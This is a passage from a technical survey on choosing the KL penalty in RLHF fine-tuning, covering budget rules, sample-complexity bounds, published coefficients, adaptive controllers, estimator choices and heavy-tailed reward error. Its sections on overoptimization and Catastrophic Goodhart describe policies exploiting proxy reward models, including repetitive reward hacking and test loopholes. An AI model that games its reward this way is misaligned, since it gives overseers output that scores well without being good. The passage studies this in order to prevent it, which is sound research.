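### Fine-tuning as a selection problem

Their model reduces fine-tuning to picking one answer from a large pool. Each answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each answer is admissible with probability p. The preference data are labels for M pairs of answers, and the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the future prompt. The reference policy picks an admissible answer without using any information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. The fine-tuned policy picks after seeing the labels and the prompt, and its average KL divergence from the reference policy can be at most K nats.

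No such policy can gain more than

σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The probability p represents the overlap between prompts. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized measure of how well preference data generalizes across prompts. At p = 1, every answer in the data could also answer every other prompt, so every comparison is useful for every prompt. If 1,000 prompts had no answers in common, p would be about 0.001, and only one compared answer in 1,000 would be useful for a given prompt.

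The proof bounds the gain twice. The first bound, the ceiling σ√(2K) mentioned earlier, follows from the inequality behind the regret formula, with r − μ in place of the reward error.

The second bound comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels give no information about any others, whose expected reward stays at μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are admissible for a given prompt. Suppose their exact gold rewards were available and the policy always chose the best one, or an unlabelled answer if they were all below μ. Let Z be its gain. Then, for any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t·(r − μ)) over those answers, and the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, the average gain is at most ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2, and the best t gives σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)).

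This second bound grants the policy far more than preference labels contain. It therefore holds for noisy labels as well as perfect ones.

### A dataset that comes close to the ceiling

To show that the ceiling isn't far too high, Aouad and colleagues construct a favourable dataset. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. With 300,000 comparisons, that covers 774 answers. Perfect labels then reveal the whole ranking. To stay within K nats, the policy draws about e^K of the admissible ranked answers at random and picks the highest. Picking one of s candidates for certain, instead of choosing among them evenly, costs at most ln s nats. The best of s Gaussian rewards exceeds the mean by about σ√(2·ln s) when s is large, so the gain is roughly

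σ·√(2·min(K, ln(p√(2M)))).

If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the construction ranks answers by their share of wins, and the loss from misranking shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

At p = 1, ln √(2M) is half of ln(2M), so the ceiling is about √2 times as high as the construction's value. Aouad and colleagues give √2 as the general gap, but the gap is wider when p is small. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the ceiling is 4.2σ and the construction's formula gives 2.0σ.

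### The budget rule

They advise letting K grow like ln(pM), which is roughly where the two limits meet. A budget that grows more slowly misses some of the available reward, and one that grows faster risks overoptimization. The theorem doesn't capture that risk, because its proxy is the exact expected gold reward given the labels. Optimizing this proxy harder never lowers gold reward on average, so an excessive budget is harmless in that setting. The evidence for overoptimization comes instead from measured curves like those of Gao and colleagues.

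With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the budget by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from 10.3 to 12.6. The achievable gain grows with the square root of the budget, so it rises by 11% (10% with the theorem's exact expression). Other values of p give different budget levels. The last column shows the β that would reach the larger budget if proxy scores were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.

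| p | Budget at 30,000 (nats) | Budget at 300,000 (nats) | Rise in achievable gain | β at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 12.6 | 11% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 13% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 18% | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 29% | 0.30 |

The rule predicts how the KL budget should grow with more preference data but doesn't determine its size. Tenfold more data adds 2.3 nats in every row, but nobody knows which row a real dataset belongs in. The constant in front of the logarithm is also uncertain, because the ceiling stops rising at ln(1 + 2pM) nats while the construction stops at half that or less. PPO adds further uncertainty because it uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

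A developer who has already found the best KL for one dataset could still use the rule to estimate the best KL for another. If the best KL was 15 nats with 30,000 comparisons, the rule gives 17.3 nats with 300,000. On the reinforcement-learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, staying at 15 nats would lose only about 0.2% of the possible gain. So if the rule is right, a tenfold increase in data is little reason to retune the budget, though β may still need rescaling if the new reward model's scores are more spread out.

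The rule β = 1/√N from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* lowers β much faster as the amount of preference data grows. Ten times more data divides β by 3.2, which multiplies the KL by ten if scores are Gaussian. Under the logarithmic rule with p = 1, the same increase in data lowers β by only about 10%. The 1/√N rule is part of an algorithm that separately guards against the worst plausible reward function, so using it in ordinary fine-tuning would be unwise.

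### Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reference policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The researchers divided each prompt's answers into 300 separate pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons. Smaller datasets used fewer prompts, down to two prompts and 600 comparisons.

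For the test, the reference policy wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-n for n up to 8,192, and approximated tilted policies by reweighting the same answers. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any strength of selection, then fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks at ten dataset sizes. Four choices of f explained the following shares of variation (R²) in some of the settings.

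| Proxy | Labels | Selection | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Noiseless | Tilted policy | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless ones. The 4-billion-parameter proxy had only noiseless labels.

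Growth in proportion to M or √M is clearly wrong. Growth in proportion to ln M is harder to rule out, because it fitted slightly better than √(ln M) for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, under both selection methods. The difference between the two forms was not statistically significant in any setting with that proxy, but √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

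Growth as √(ln M) is hard to distinguish from growth as ln M because ln M only about doubles over the experiment, from 6.4 to 12.6. If the two curves agree at both ends of this range, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. They diverge slowly at larger M. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the rise already observed if growth follows √(ln M), and 74% if it follows ln M.

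The selection model fits well but doesn't really explain the results. It treats rewards as independent, so labels on some answers give no information about new ones. The test used new answers to new prompts, where the model, taken literally, predicts no gain. Even among the labelled answers, separate pairs show only which of two answers is better, so every winner would have the same expected reward, 0.56σ above average, however many pairs there were. The growth must come from the proxies' ability to generalize from one answer to another, which the model represents only crudely, through p. The real gold scores also weren't Gaussian. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the scores were skewed, with a longer tail of bad answers.

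### The height of the peak and its position

These fits describe how high gold reward gets, but a budget rule requires the number of nats at which it peaks. The researchers located each peak by measuring gold reward at every strength of selection, and they didn't fit a law to its position. They couldn't have checked the rule at p = 1 for most of the dataset sizes, because best-of-8,192 is only 8.0 nats from the reference policy and ln M exceeds 8.0 once M passes about 3,000.

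When the peak rises, the KL at which it occurs can also shift by a different amount than the rule predicts. On the reinforcement-learning curve d·(a − b·ln d), with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats. Lowering b until the peak is 11% higher moves it to 11.0 nats, a shift of 3.6 nats rather than the 2.3 the rule predicts.

Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and policy training to future work. They also enlarged their datasets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Human preference datasets often have only a few comparisons per prompt, so a given M might be more or less useful there than it was here.

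### Faster learning at a fixed coefficient

Sample-complexity theory also links the KL penalty to the amount of data. For a given β, it bounds the number of samples a learner needs to come within ε of the best value of the penalized objective. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that for small ε this number grows like 1/(βε) instead of the usual 1/ε², with either direct ratings or preference labels. It also proves lower bounds with the same dependence on β and ε.

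Learning with the KL penalty takes fewer samples because of the strong concavity described earlier. An error Δ in the learned reward lowers the objective by at most about 1/β times the average of Δ², and with n samples Δ² shrinks like 1/n. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to Δ, which shrinks only like 1/√n. To get the faster rate, Zhao and colleagues collect a first batch of answers from the reference policy and train an intermediate policy on the resulting labels. They collect the rest from that policy, whose answers are closer to those the final policy will give.

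*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly exact rates when all the data come from the reference policy. With S prompts, A possible answers and n rated answers, the loss shrinks like SAC/(βn) when the penalty β is strong and like √(SAC/n) when it is weak. Here C is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any answer. The two rates meet near β = √(SAC/n).

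That value doesn't give a rule for choosing β in advance, because changing β also changes the objective used to measure the loss. A larger β makes the target easier to reach by moving it closer to the reference policy. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* shows that a very strong penalty requires no data. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy gives a single answer, the reference policy falls short of the penalized optimum by at most 1/(8β). At β = 10, this gap is at most 0.0125 before any training. To approximate the unpenalized optimum, one must shrink β along with ε, and the number of samples needed again grows like 1/ε².

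*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* avoids this circularity by judging policies on expected gold reward without the KL penalty and treating the penalty as part of the algorithm, so it can recommend a value of β. Most later work keeps β fixed. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, extend the faster rate to decisions with several steps. The guarantee for their simpler algorithm contains a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/β) for H steps, which is about 500 million for one step at β = 0.1. Lowering the estimates that rest on little data removes this factor.

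*Beyond RLHF* (2025) questions the objective itself. Regularization normally fades as data accumulate, but if β goes to zero, the tilted policy gives only top-scoring answers, which is undesirable in a language model. The paper assumes that people's preferences reveal an ideal language model π*, and that the odds of preferring one answer to another equal the ratio of their probabilities under π*, raised to a power γ. The true reward is then γ·ln π*, up to a constant, and the tilted policy is proportional to π0·(π*)^(γ/β). In general, no β makes this equal to π*, because π0 stays in the formula. In the paper's experiment, standard RLHF failed to converge to π* even with β tuned at every sample size. If the KL penalty is replaced with a bonus of γ times the policy's entropy, the exact optimum is π*.

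### Clipped log ratios and the reward error

When training code averages sampled log ratios to estimate the KL divergence, a few extreme ones can dominate. One remedy is to clip each log ratio to the range from −c to c. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the clipped objective measured on a sample and the true penalized objective with gold reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

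(1 + 2βc)·s + √(1 + χ²)·e + β·E[excess].

The sampling error s at 95% confidence is √(ln 80/(2n)) + √(ln 80/(2nk)), where n is the number of prompts and k is the number of answers per prompt. The reward model's root-mean-square error on the distribution its training data came from is e. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses the same divergence as a penalty. The excess is how far a log ratio's size exceeds c.

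The bound gives a rule for choosing c. Raising c slightly increases the first term by 2βs per unit of c and reduces the last term by β times the share of log ratios beyond c. These changes balance when that share equals 2s. With one answer per prompt, the rule clips the most extreme 6% of log ratios for 10,000 prompts and 19% for 1,000 prompts. Because β cancels out of the calculation, the rule can't be used to choose β.

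Tang and colleagues also recommend how to divide a sampling budget. If only generating answers uses the budget, one answer per prompt is best. If processing a new prompt uses eight times as much of the budget as generating an answer, they recommend four answers per prompt. For preference data, they suggest collecting comparisons close to the policy's own answers, but they don't derive a rule for the number of labels, and they take β as given.

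Their second term suggests another argument for a logarithmic budget, although they don't make it. If the prompts are the same in training and use, and the reference policy supplied the training answers, 1 + χ² is the factor, described earlier, by which reweighting reduces the effective sample size. This factor is at least e^K, and best-of-n comes close to this minimum. When the factor is near e^K and the error e falls like 1/√M, the second term stays constant if K grows like ln M, again by 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase in data. For tilted policies with Gaussian scores, the factor is e^(2K), so the budget grows half as fast. If the error falls more slowly than 1/√M, the budget should also grow more slowly.

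Unlike the selection model, this argument concerns the harm that reward error can do, so exceeding the budget has a downside. It does not set the size of the budget, because someone still has to decide how much error to tolerate. With e = 0.05, keeping the second term below 0.5 limits the KL to 4.6 nats, and keeping it below 0.1 limits the KL to 1.4 nats.

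## Fixed, scheduled and adaptive coefficients in practice

The amount of preference data suggests how a KL budget should grow but doesn't determine its size. Developers usually reuse a coefficient from an earlier recipe, try several, or set a target KL and let software adjust β during training.

### Published values

The clearest published search for a good coefficient is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, where people rated answers from policies trained with different values. Coefficients of 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best value was around 0.01 to 0.02. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used 0.02 and 0.03 because a gold reward model showed some improvement at those values. *Baichuan 2* (2023) describes a schedule in which the coefficient started high and fell during training.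 *Llama 2* (2023) uses smaller coefficients for larger models.

Some newer training methods use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, and DeepSeek later used it to train the reasoning model R1-Zero, using rules to check the answers. *EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO so that the KL coefficient depends on accuracy.

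| Recipe | Coefficient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 0.1 for news articles, 0.03 for Reddit posts | Learned, scaled to variance 1 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Best at 0.01 to 0.02 | Learned |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 0.001 | Learned |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | 0.01 (7B and 13B), 0.005 (34B and 70B) | Learned, whitened |
| *Baichuan 2*, 2023 | 0.2, falling to 0.005 | Learned |
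| *DeepSeekMath*, 2024 | 0.04 | Learned |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | 0.001 | Checked by rules |
| Lin and colleagues, 2026 | 0.02 times a factor from 0.5 to 0.88 | Checked by rules |

The smallest of these values gives a very weak penalty. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, a policy at β = 0.01 can move 50 nats from the reference model and incur a penalty of only half a standard deviation of reward. Many runs probably end before the penalty balances the reward. The Llama 2 runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations, and the developers used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. A small penalty can still be useful, since the InstructGPT policy did worse without one even though its training also mixed in ordinary pretraining text.

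The best β also depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. With the smaller one, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. With the larger one, β could be smaller, and results were better at that setting. A lower β improved results on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the answers, but reduced accuracy on grade-school math. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the AlpacaEval improvement partly reflects training on the judge's own preferences.

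### Different penalties under the same name

Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the effective penalty, which is why the Llama 2 developers whitened their scores (shifted and rescaled them to a standard range). GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt, subtracting the average reward of the prompt's answers and dividing by their standard deviation, so the trade-off set by a fixed published coefficient differs from prompt to prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are right and 0.33 when one in eight is. A coefficient of 0.02 then has the same effect as a coefficient of 0.01 on the original rewards in the first case and 0.0066 in the second.

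Length matters as well. In *OpenRLHF* (2024), a training library, the penalty applies at every token, and its sum over an answer estimates the KL for that answer. If another program subtracts the average per token from a single score for the answer, then for a 200-token answer a coefficient of 0.1 is only as strong as 0.0005 on the sum. (Averaging the whole loss over tokens, as GRPO does, has no such effect within an answer because it shrinks the reward term equally.)

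Programs also estimate the KL differently. Let v be the probability of a sampled token under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The two common estimators are

K1 = −ln v and K3 = v − 1 − ln v.

Both estimators average to the KL divergence, because v averages to 1 over the current policy's tokens. K3 is never negative and usually varies less between samples than the other. PPO implementations traditionally subtract the estimate from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss.

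These choices can change what training optimizes. When the estimate is in the loss, the software differentiates it at the sampled tokens but ignores how the policy affects which tokens are sampled. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient for all four combinations and tests them on math problems with Qwen and Llama models. For a one-token answer, the paper's formulas imply the following.

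| Estimator | Placement | What the average gradient reduces | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | KL(π‖π0) | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Nothing | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π) | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | KL(π0‖π) | Stable |

Only the K1 estimator of KL, placed in the reward, gives the intended penalty. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so a larger β adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. Shah and colleagues saw instability with Qwen at coefficients of 0.1 and 1, and with Llama at every value they tried except 0.1.

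The earlier two-answer example, where the reference policy gives each answer half the time, helps explain why K3 in the reward leads to collapse. At 90% for answer A, KL(π‖π0) is 0.37 and KL(π0‖π) is 0.51. The penalty works to reduce the first minus the second, which is already −0.14. Moving further toward A reduces it more, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

GRPO usually puts the k3 estimator in the loss, which restrains the policy but effectively penalizes KL(π_ref‖π) instead of the intended KL(π‖π_ref). Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability, and A scores one point higher. At β = 1 the two penalties give similar policies, with A at 73% under the intended penalty and 71% under the k3 loss. At β = 0.1, B keeps 0.005% under the intended penalty and 4.8% under the k3 loss, about a thousand times as much. A coefficient of 0.1 from a PPO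 paper therefore can't be carried over to GRPO, even if the reward scores are identical.

### A controller that finds the coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they chose a target K and adjusted β after every batch:

e = (KL − K)/K, clipped to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

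new β = β · (1 + 0.1·e).

β rises when the KL is above the target and falls when the KL is below it. The factor 0.1 is the gain, and together with the clip it limits each change in β to 2%.

A simple simulation shows how long this takes. It assumes that proxy scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and that the policy immediately reaches the tilted policy for each β, so KL = 1/(2β²). The run starts at β = 0.1, and the target of 5 nats requires β = 0.316.

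| Updates | β | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 0.149 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 0.221 | 10.3 |
| 54 | 0.291 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 0.310 | 5.2 |

For the first 54 updates, β rises by the maximum of 2% each time. After that, the error shrinks by about a fifth per update, and the KL comes within 1% of the target by update 67. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million answers in batches of 512 or 1,024, which is roughly 2,000 to 4,000 updates, so a delay of 60 updates mattered little. The same delay would take up 15% to 30% of a run of 200 to 400 iterations, like those for Llama 2. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used a gain of 0.2, which would roughly halve the delay.

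*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an older rule that changes β by larger amounts. The rule doubles β when the KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves it when the KL is below the target divided by 1.5. This KL measures the change from the policy just before the update, so the rule limits the size of each update but not the total distance from the reference policy.

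The rule can fail to settle when it is applied to the total distance. In the same simulation, β would double from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.4, taking the KL from 50 nats to 12.5 and then to 3.1. That is below the lower limit of 3.3, so β would return to 0.2 and the KL to 12.5, and β would keep alternating between 0.2 and 0.4. This happens because doubling β divides the KL by four, which is enough to skip over the acceptable range, whose upper limit is only 2.25 times its lower limit.

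Schulman and colleagues found only a small benefit from adapting β in tests on seven simulated robotics tasks. Adaptive coefficients scored between 0.68 and 0.74, and fixed coefficients between 0.62 and 0.72, on a scale where 1 was the best result on each task. PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update, reached 0.82 without any KL penalty.

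A controller adjusts β automatically if the scale of the scores changes, but it doesn't choose the KL target and has no information about gold reward. Ziegler and colleagues set different targets for different tasks, between 6 and 10 nats. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still searched over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded runs that ended above 20 nats. The controller could not have supplied this limit, which came from reading the policies' outputs and finding that larger KL values tended to come with repetitive reward hacking.

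### Lag, noise and averages

A real policy starts at the reference policy and takes time to move, so the first KL measurements are near zero whatever β is, and the controller weakens the penalty. Suppose the run starts at the correct coefficient, 0.316, and each update moves √KL 5% of the way to its value for the tilted policy. By update 26, the controller has lowered β to 0.19. The KL then overshoots its target of 5 nats and peaks at 7.8 around update 42. With β fixed at 0.316, the KL would never have exceeded 5 nats in this model.

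*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run that looks like the later part of this pattern. PPO with adaptive control started at β = 0.05, and its reward began to fall partway through training. The paper attributes the drop to the policy moving so far from the original that the KL term dominated the reward.

A higher gain shortens the delay but makes β follow random variation in the KL estimate. If scores are Gaussian, the log ratio for one answer has a standard deviation of √(2K), where K is the KL in nats. The KL estimate therefore has a typical error of about 2% at 5 nats with a batch of 1,024 answers, and 41% at 3 nats with a batch of four. With the batch of four, the measured error would hit the 20% clip in about six updates out of ten even if the KL were exactly on target.

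*Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) used settings close to these, with four prompts per batch, a target of 3 and a starting coefficient of 0.5. It trained with Hugging Face's TRL library, whose controller sets the gain to the batch size divided by a "horizon", which defaults to 10,000. With that default, a batch of 1,024 gives almost exactly the gain of 0.1 in the original experiments, but a batch of four gives 0.0004. A gain that small filters out the noise, but it leaves the coefficient practically fixed, able to rise by at most 1.4% in the run's 180 updates.

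The controller also holds only the average KL over prompts at its target. At a common β, the KL for each prompt is proportional to the variance of its scores. If scores are three times as spread out on half the prompts as on the other half, an average of 5 nats means 9 nats on the first half and 1 on the second. This division gives the most proxy reward for the total KL. But if the wide spread comes from errors in the reward model, the policy moves furthest on the prompts where the scores are least reliable.

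### Newer controllers

Recent variants change either the update formula or the quantity it responds to. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power-converter circuits, multiplies β by exp(c·(KL − K)), where c is a constant, and keeps it between fixed limits. The error is in nats instead of a percentage of the target, so with c = 0.1, a KL of 50 and a target of 5, one update would multiply β by 90 without the limits. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses the doubling-and-halving rule to control the size of each policy update, with a target of 0.02 nats and β between 0.01 and 5.

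*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which responds to the current error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. The rule from Ziegler and colleagues mostly accumulates past errors, which is why β kept falling in the simulation while the policy was still catching up. A derivative term could have started raising β as soon as the KL was climbing quickly.

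Pixelis is an 8-billion-parameter model that works on images and videos with tools such as zooming and tracking. A PID controller holds its average KL near 0.15 nats per token, or 15 nats for a 100-token answer. In a later stage, the model keeps learning while in use, with a limit on its KL from a slow-moving average of its past versions. When Zhou removed the safety controls from that stage, the KL rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This is evidence for limiting the KL, but it doesn't show whether PID control is better than a simpler controller.

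Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, also adjusted β according to the measured divergence. They trained small models to analyse scientific arguments, with a reward that combined correctness, logical consistency, use of evidence and format. They intended the adaptive penalty to prevent reward hacking while keeping the answers varied.

Lin and colleagues tie β to the share of correct answers in each batch rather than to the measured KL. The coefficient is 0.02·(tanh(accuracy) + 1)/2, which is 0.010 when every answer is wrong and 0.018 when every answer is right. They reason that a failing policy should be free to move away from a weak reference policy, while drifting could do more harm to a successful one.

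The evidence for this rule is thin. Lin and colleagues measured how often at least one of 32 attempts was correct on six mathematics benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter model, changing only the KL coefficient raised the average from 74.0% to 75.2%. All the gain came from one competition, AIME 2025, where ten percentage points correspond to three problems. Two benchmarks didn't change, and three got slightly worse. Changing which problems the model practised on helped more, raising the average to 76.3%. The new coefficient was also always below the baseline's 0.02. A lower fixed coefficient might have done as well, but the ablation didn't include one.

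Accuracy is a usable signal there because a program checks the answers. With a learned reward model, the corresponding signal would be the proxy reward, which keeps rising during overoptimization.

### Changing the coefficient in preference optimization

DPO doesn't sample from the policy, so a controller of the same kind would need extra samples to measure the KL. *β-DPO* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the training pairs instead. For each batch, it computes M, the average gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and sets

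β = β0·(1 + c·(M − M0)),

where M0 is a running average of the gap and c is a constant. With c = 0.6, a batch whose gap is half a point above average gets a coefficient 30% larger than β0. Wu and colleagues found that the best β varied with how informative the pairs were. Pairs of similar quality favoured a smaller β. They reported higher win rates than with a fixed coefficient, but their method also filters out unusual pairs.

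*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related method that adjusts β for each pair of answers, based on how the policy's preference between them would change if β were slightly larger or smaller.

Varying β this way makes the trained policy harder to interpret. If two pairs for the same prompt use different coefficients, the same policy implies different rewards under each, and there may not be a single tilted policy that fits both. The adjustment may still improve training, but β then acts more like a weight on each pair than the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

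### Limits on reward

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied rewards that combine several reward models, each measuring one aspect of quality. Beyond some score, each component stops being a useful guide, and they found that this point depends on how the components correlate. Their method gives each component a threshold and learns its weight as a Lagrange multiplier, so the weight falls when raising the score further would take it past its useful range.

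With one reward model, this resembles the Morozov formulation of the penalty, which minimizes the KL subject to a reward threshold. In the earlier glitch example, gold reward peaks near β = 0.4, where proxy reward is 0.67. Training to a proxy reward of 0.67 and no further would give the same policy.

A reward threshold may transfer better than a KL budget between training methods, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL. But it transfers worse between reward models because their scores have different units. To find the thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues measured where a separate evaluation score peaked, and they proposed a search that does this within one training run. Both approaches need the gold reward or a substitute for it, as does a search over β.

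### From adaptive control to no penalty

Adaptive control is now uncommon in major recipes. Lambert describes a return to small fixed coefficients or, in many recipes for reasoning models, to no KL term at all. With a learned reward model, a KL penalty is still the norm, according to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book. The open-instruct library uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05 in the loss. TRL's adaptive controller last appeared in version 0.11.4, and the developers deleted it when they rewrote the library. The controller is still available elsewhere, including as PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* and in OpenDILab's *lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, and new papers still use versions of it.

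Developers have gone further in dropping the KL penalty where a program can check the answers. There is then no learned reward model to exploit, although a policy can still find loopholes in a badly written test. Dropping the penalty also lets the policy move further from a reference model that may be much worse at the task, and it avoids running that model on every sampled answer.

Lambert reports that GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained without the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Moonshot's Kimi K2 through K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, sets β to zero because a small penalty lowered reward in tests, although it made collapses less severe.

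Even without a penalty, the policy's movement can stay limited. In one run that Lambert shows, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained at β = 0 for about a million answers. Its reward climbed while its KL rose and then fluctuated. Reinforcement learning works from answers that the policy already gives, which tends to keep each change local. Lambert cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones close to the original in KL.

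In agent training, the main concern has shifted from drift away from the reference policy to drift between the policy that generates answers and the policy being trained. Large systems often use separate programs for generation and training, and the policy may have changed by the time it trains on an answer. TMax training runs showed more instability in tasks with over ten turns and none in tasks with fewer than five. Several 2026 recipes therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the generating and training policies. This limits the gap between those two policies but does not limit the distance from the reference policy.

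Shah and colleagues found that the older penalty could still stabilize training in these systems when answers came from outdated versions of the policy. When answers came from the current policy, the version of the penalty with the correct gradient gave better results than the incorrect ones, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

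## When changing the coefficient does not solve the problem

Every method of choosing β so far assumes that some value gives a good policy. If the reward model's errors have heavy tails, no positive β puts a limit on proxy reward. If the errors are bounded but occur on rare answers, a best β exists, but its policy may be only slightly better than the reference policy. Some researchers have therefore changed the penalty, and others have tried to repair the reward, though most of these methods have their own coefficient.

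### Heavy-tailed error defeats every coefficient

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. A tail of 1/x³ is heavy, while Gaussian and exponential tails are light. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

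The construction starts with a high threshold t. Let p be the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores above t. The new policy raises this probability to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative probabilities unchanged among the answers above t and among the rest. Answers above t score at least t, so they add at least about c to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is about (c/t)·ln(c/(t·p)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises while the gain in proxy reward remains.

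Suppose that p = 1/t³, c = 10, and gold reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Then the gain in gold reward is at most σ√(2K), the ceiling given earlier.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Largest possible gain in gold reward | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.07 | 10 million |
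| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.008 | 1 billion |

Using a probability of 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t makes the gain in proxy reward grow without limit, and the KL still vanishes.

With such a tail, the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every positive β, so the tilted policy doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no maximum. A KL budget also fails, because any positive budget allows policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward.

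Training won't necessarily find these policies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers it more likely that reward and KL would both keep growing under a fixed coefficient, which could still improve gold reward. It is more pessimistic about runs that cap the KL or steer it to a target, as adaptive controllers do. A policy with a fixed KL can make its hacks more extreme only by hacking less often or by letting its ordinary answers get worse. Once proxy reward is very large, letting ordinary answers get worse lowers it much less than hacking less often does.

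### Light tails help only if the error is independent

With an exponential tail, p = e^(−t), the same construction needs about c nats to gain c points of proxy reward, so the penalty does limit the policy. If the error e is also independent of gold reward under the reference policy, the tilt separates into two factors:

exp((r + e)/β) = exp(r/β) · exp(e/β).

The second factor doesn't affect the distribution of gold reward, so that distribution is the same as if training had used the gold reward itself. The error increases the KL but never lowers gold reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* has a theorem to this effect, in which gold reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The theorem requires independence, although its statement omits that assumption, and the paper acknowledges that real reward models seem to violate the assumption.

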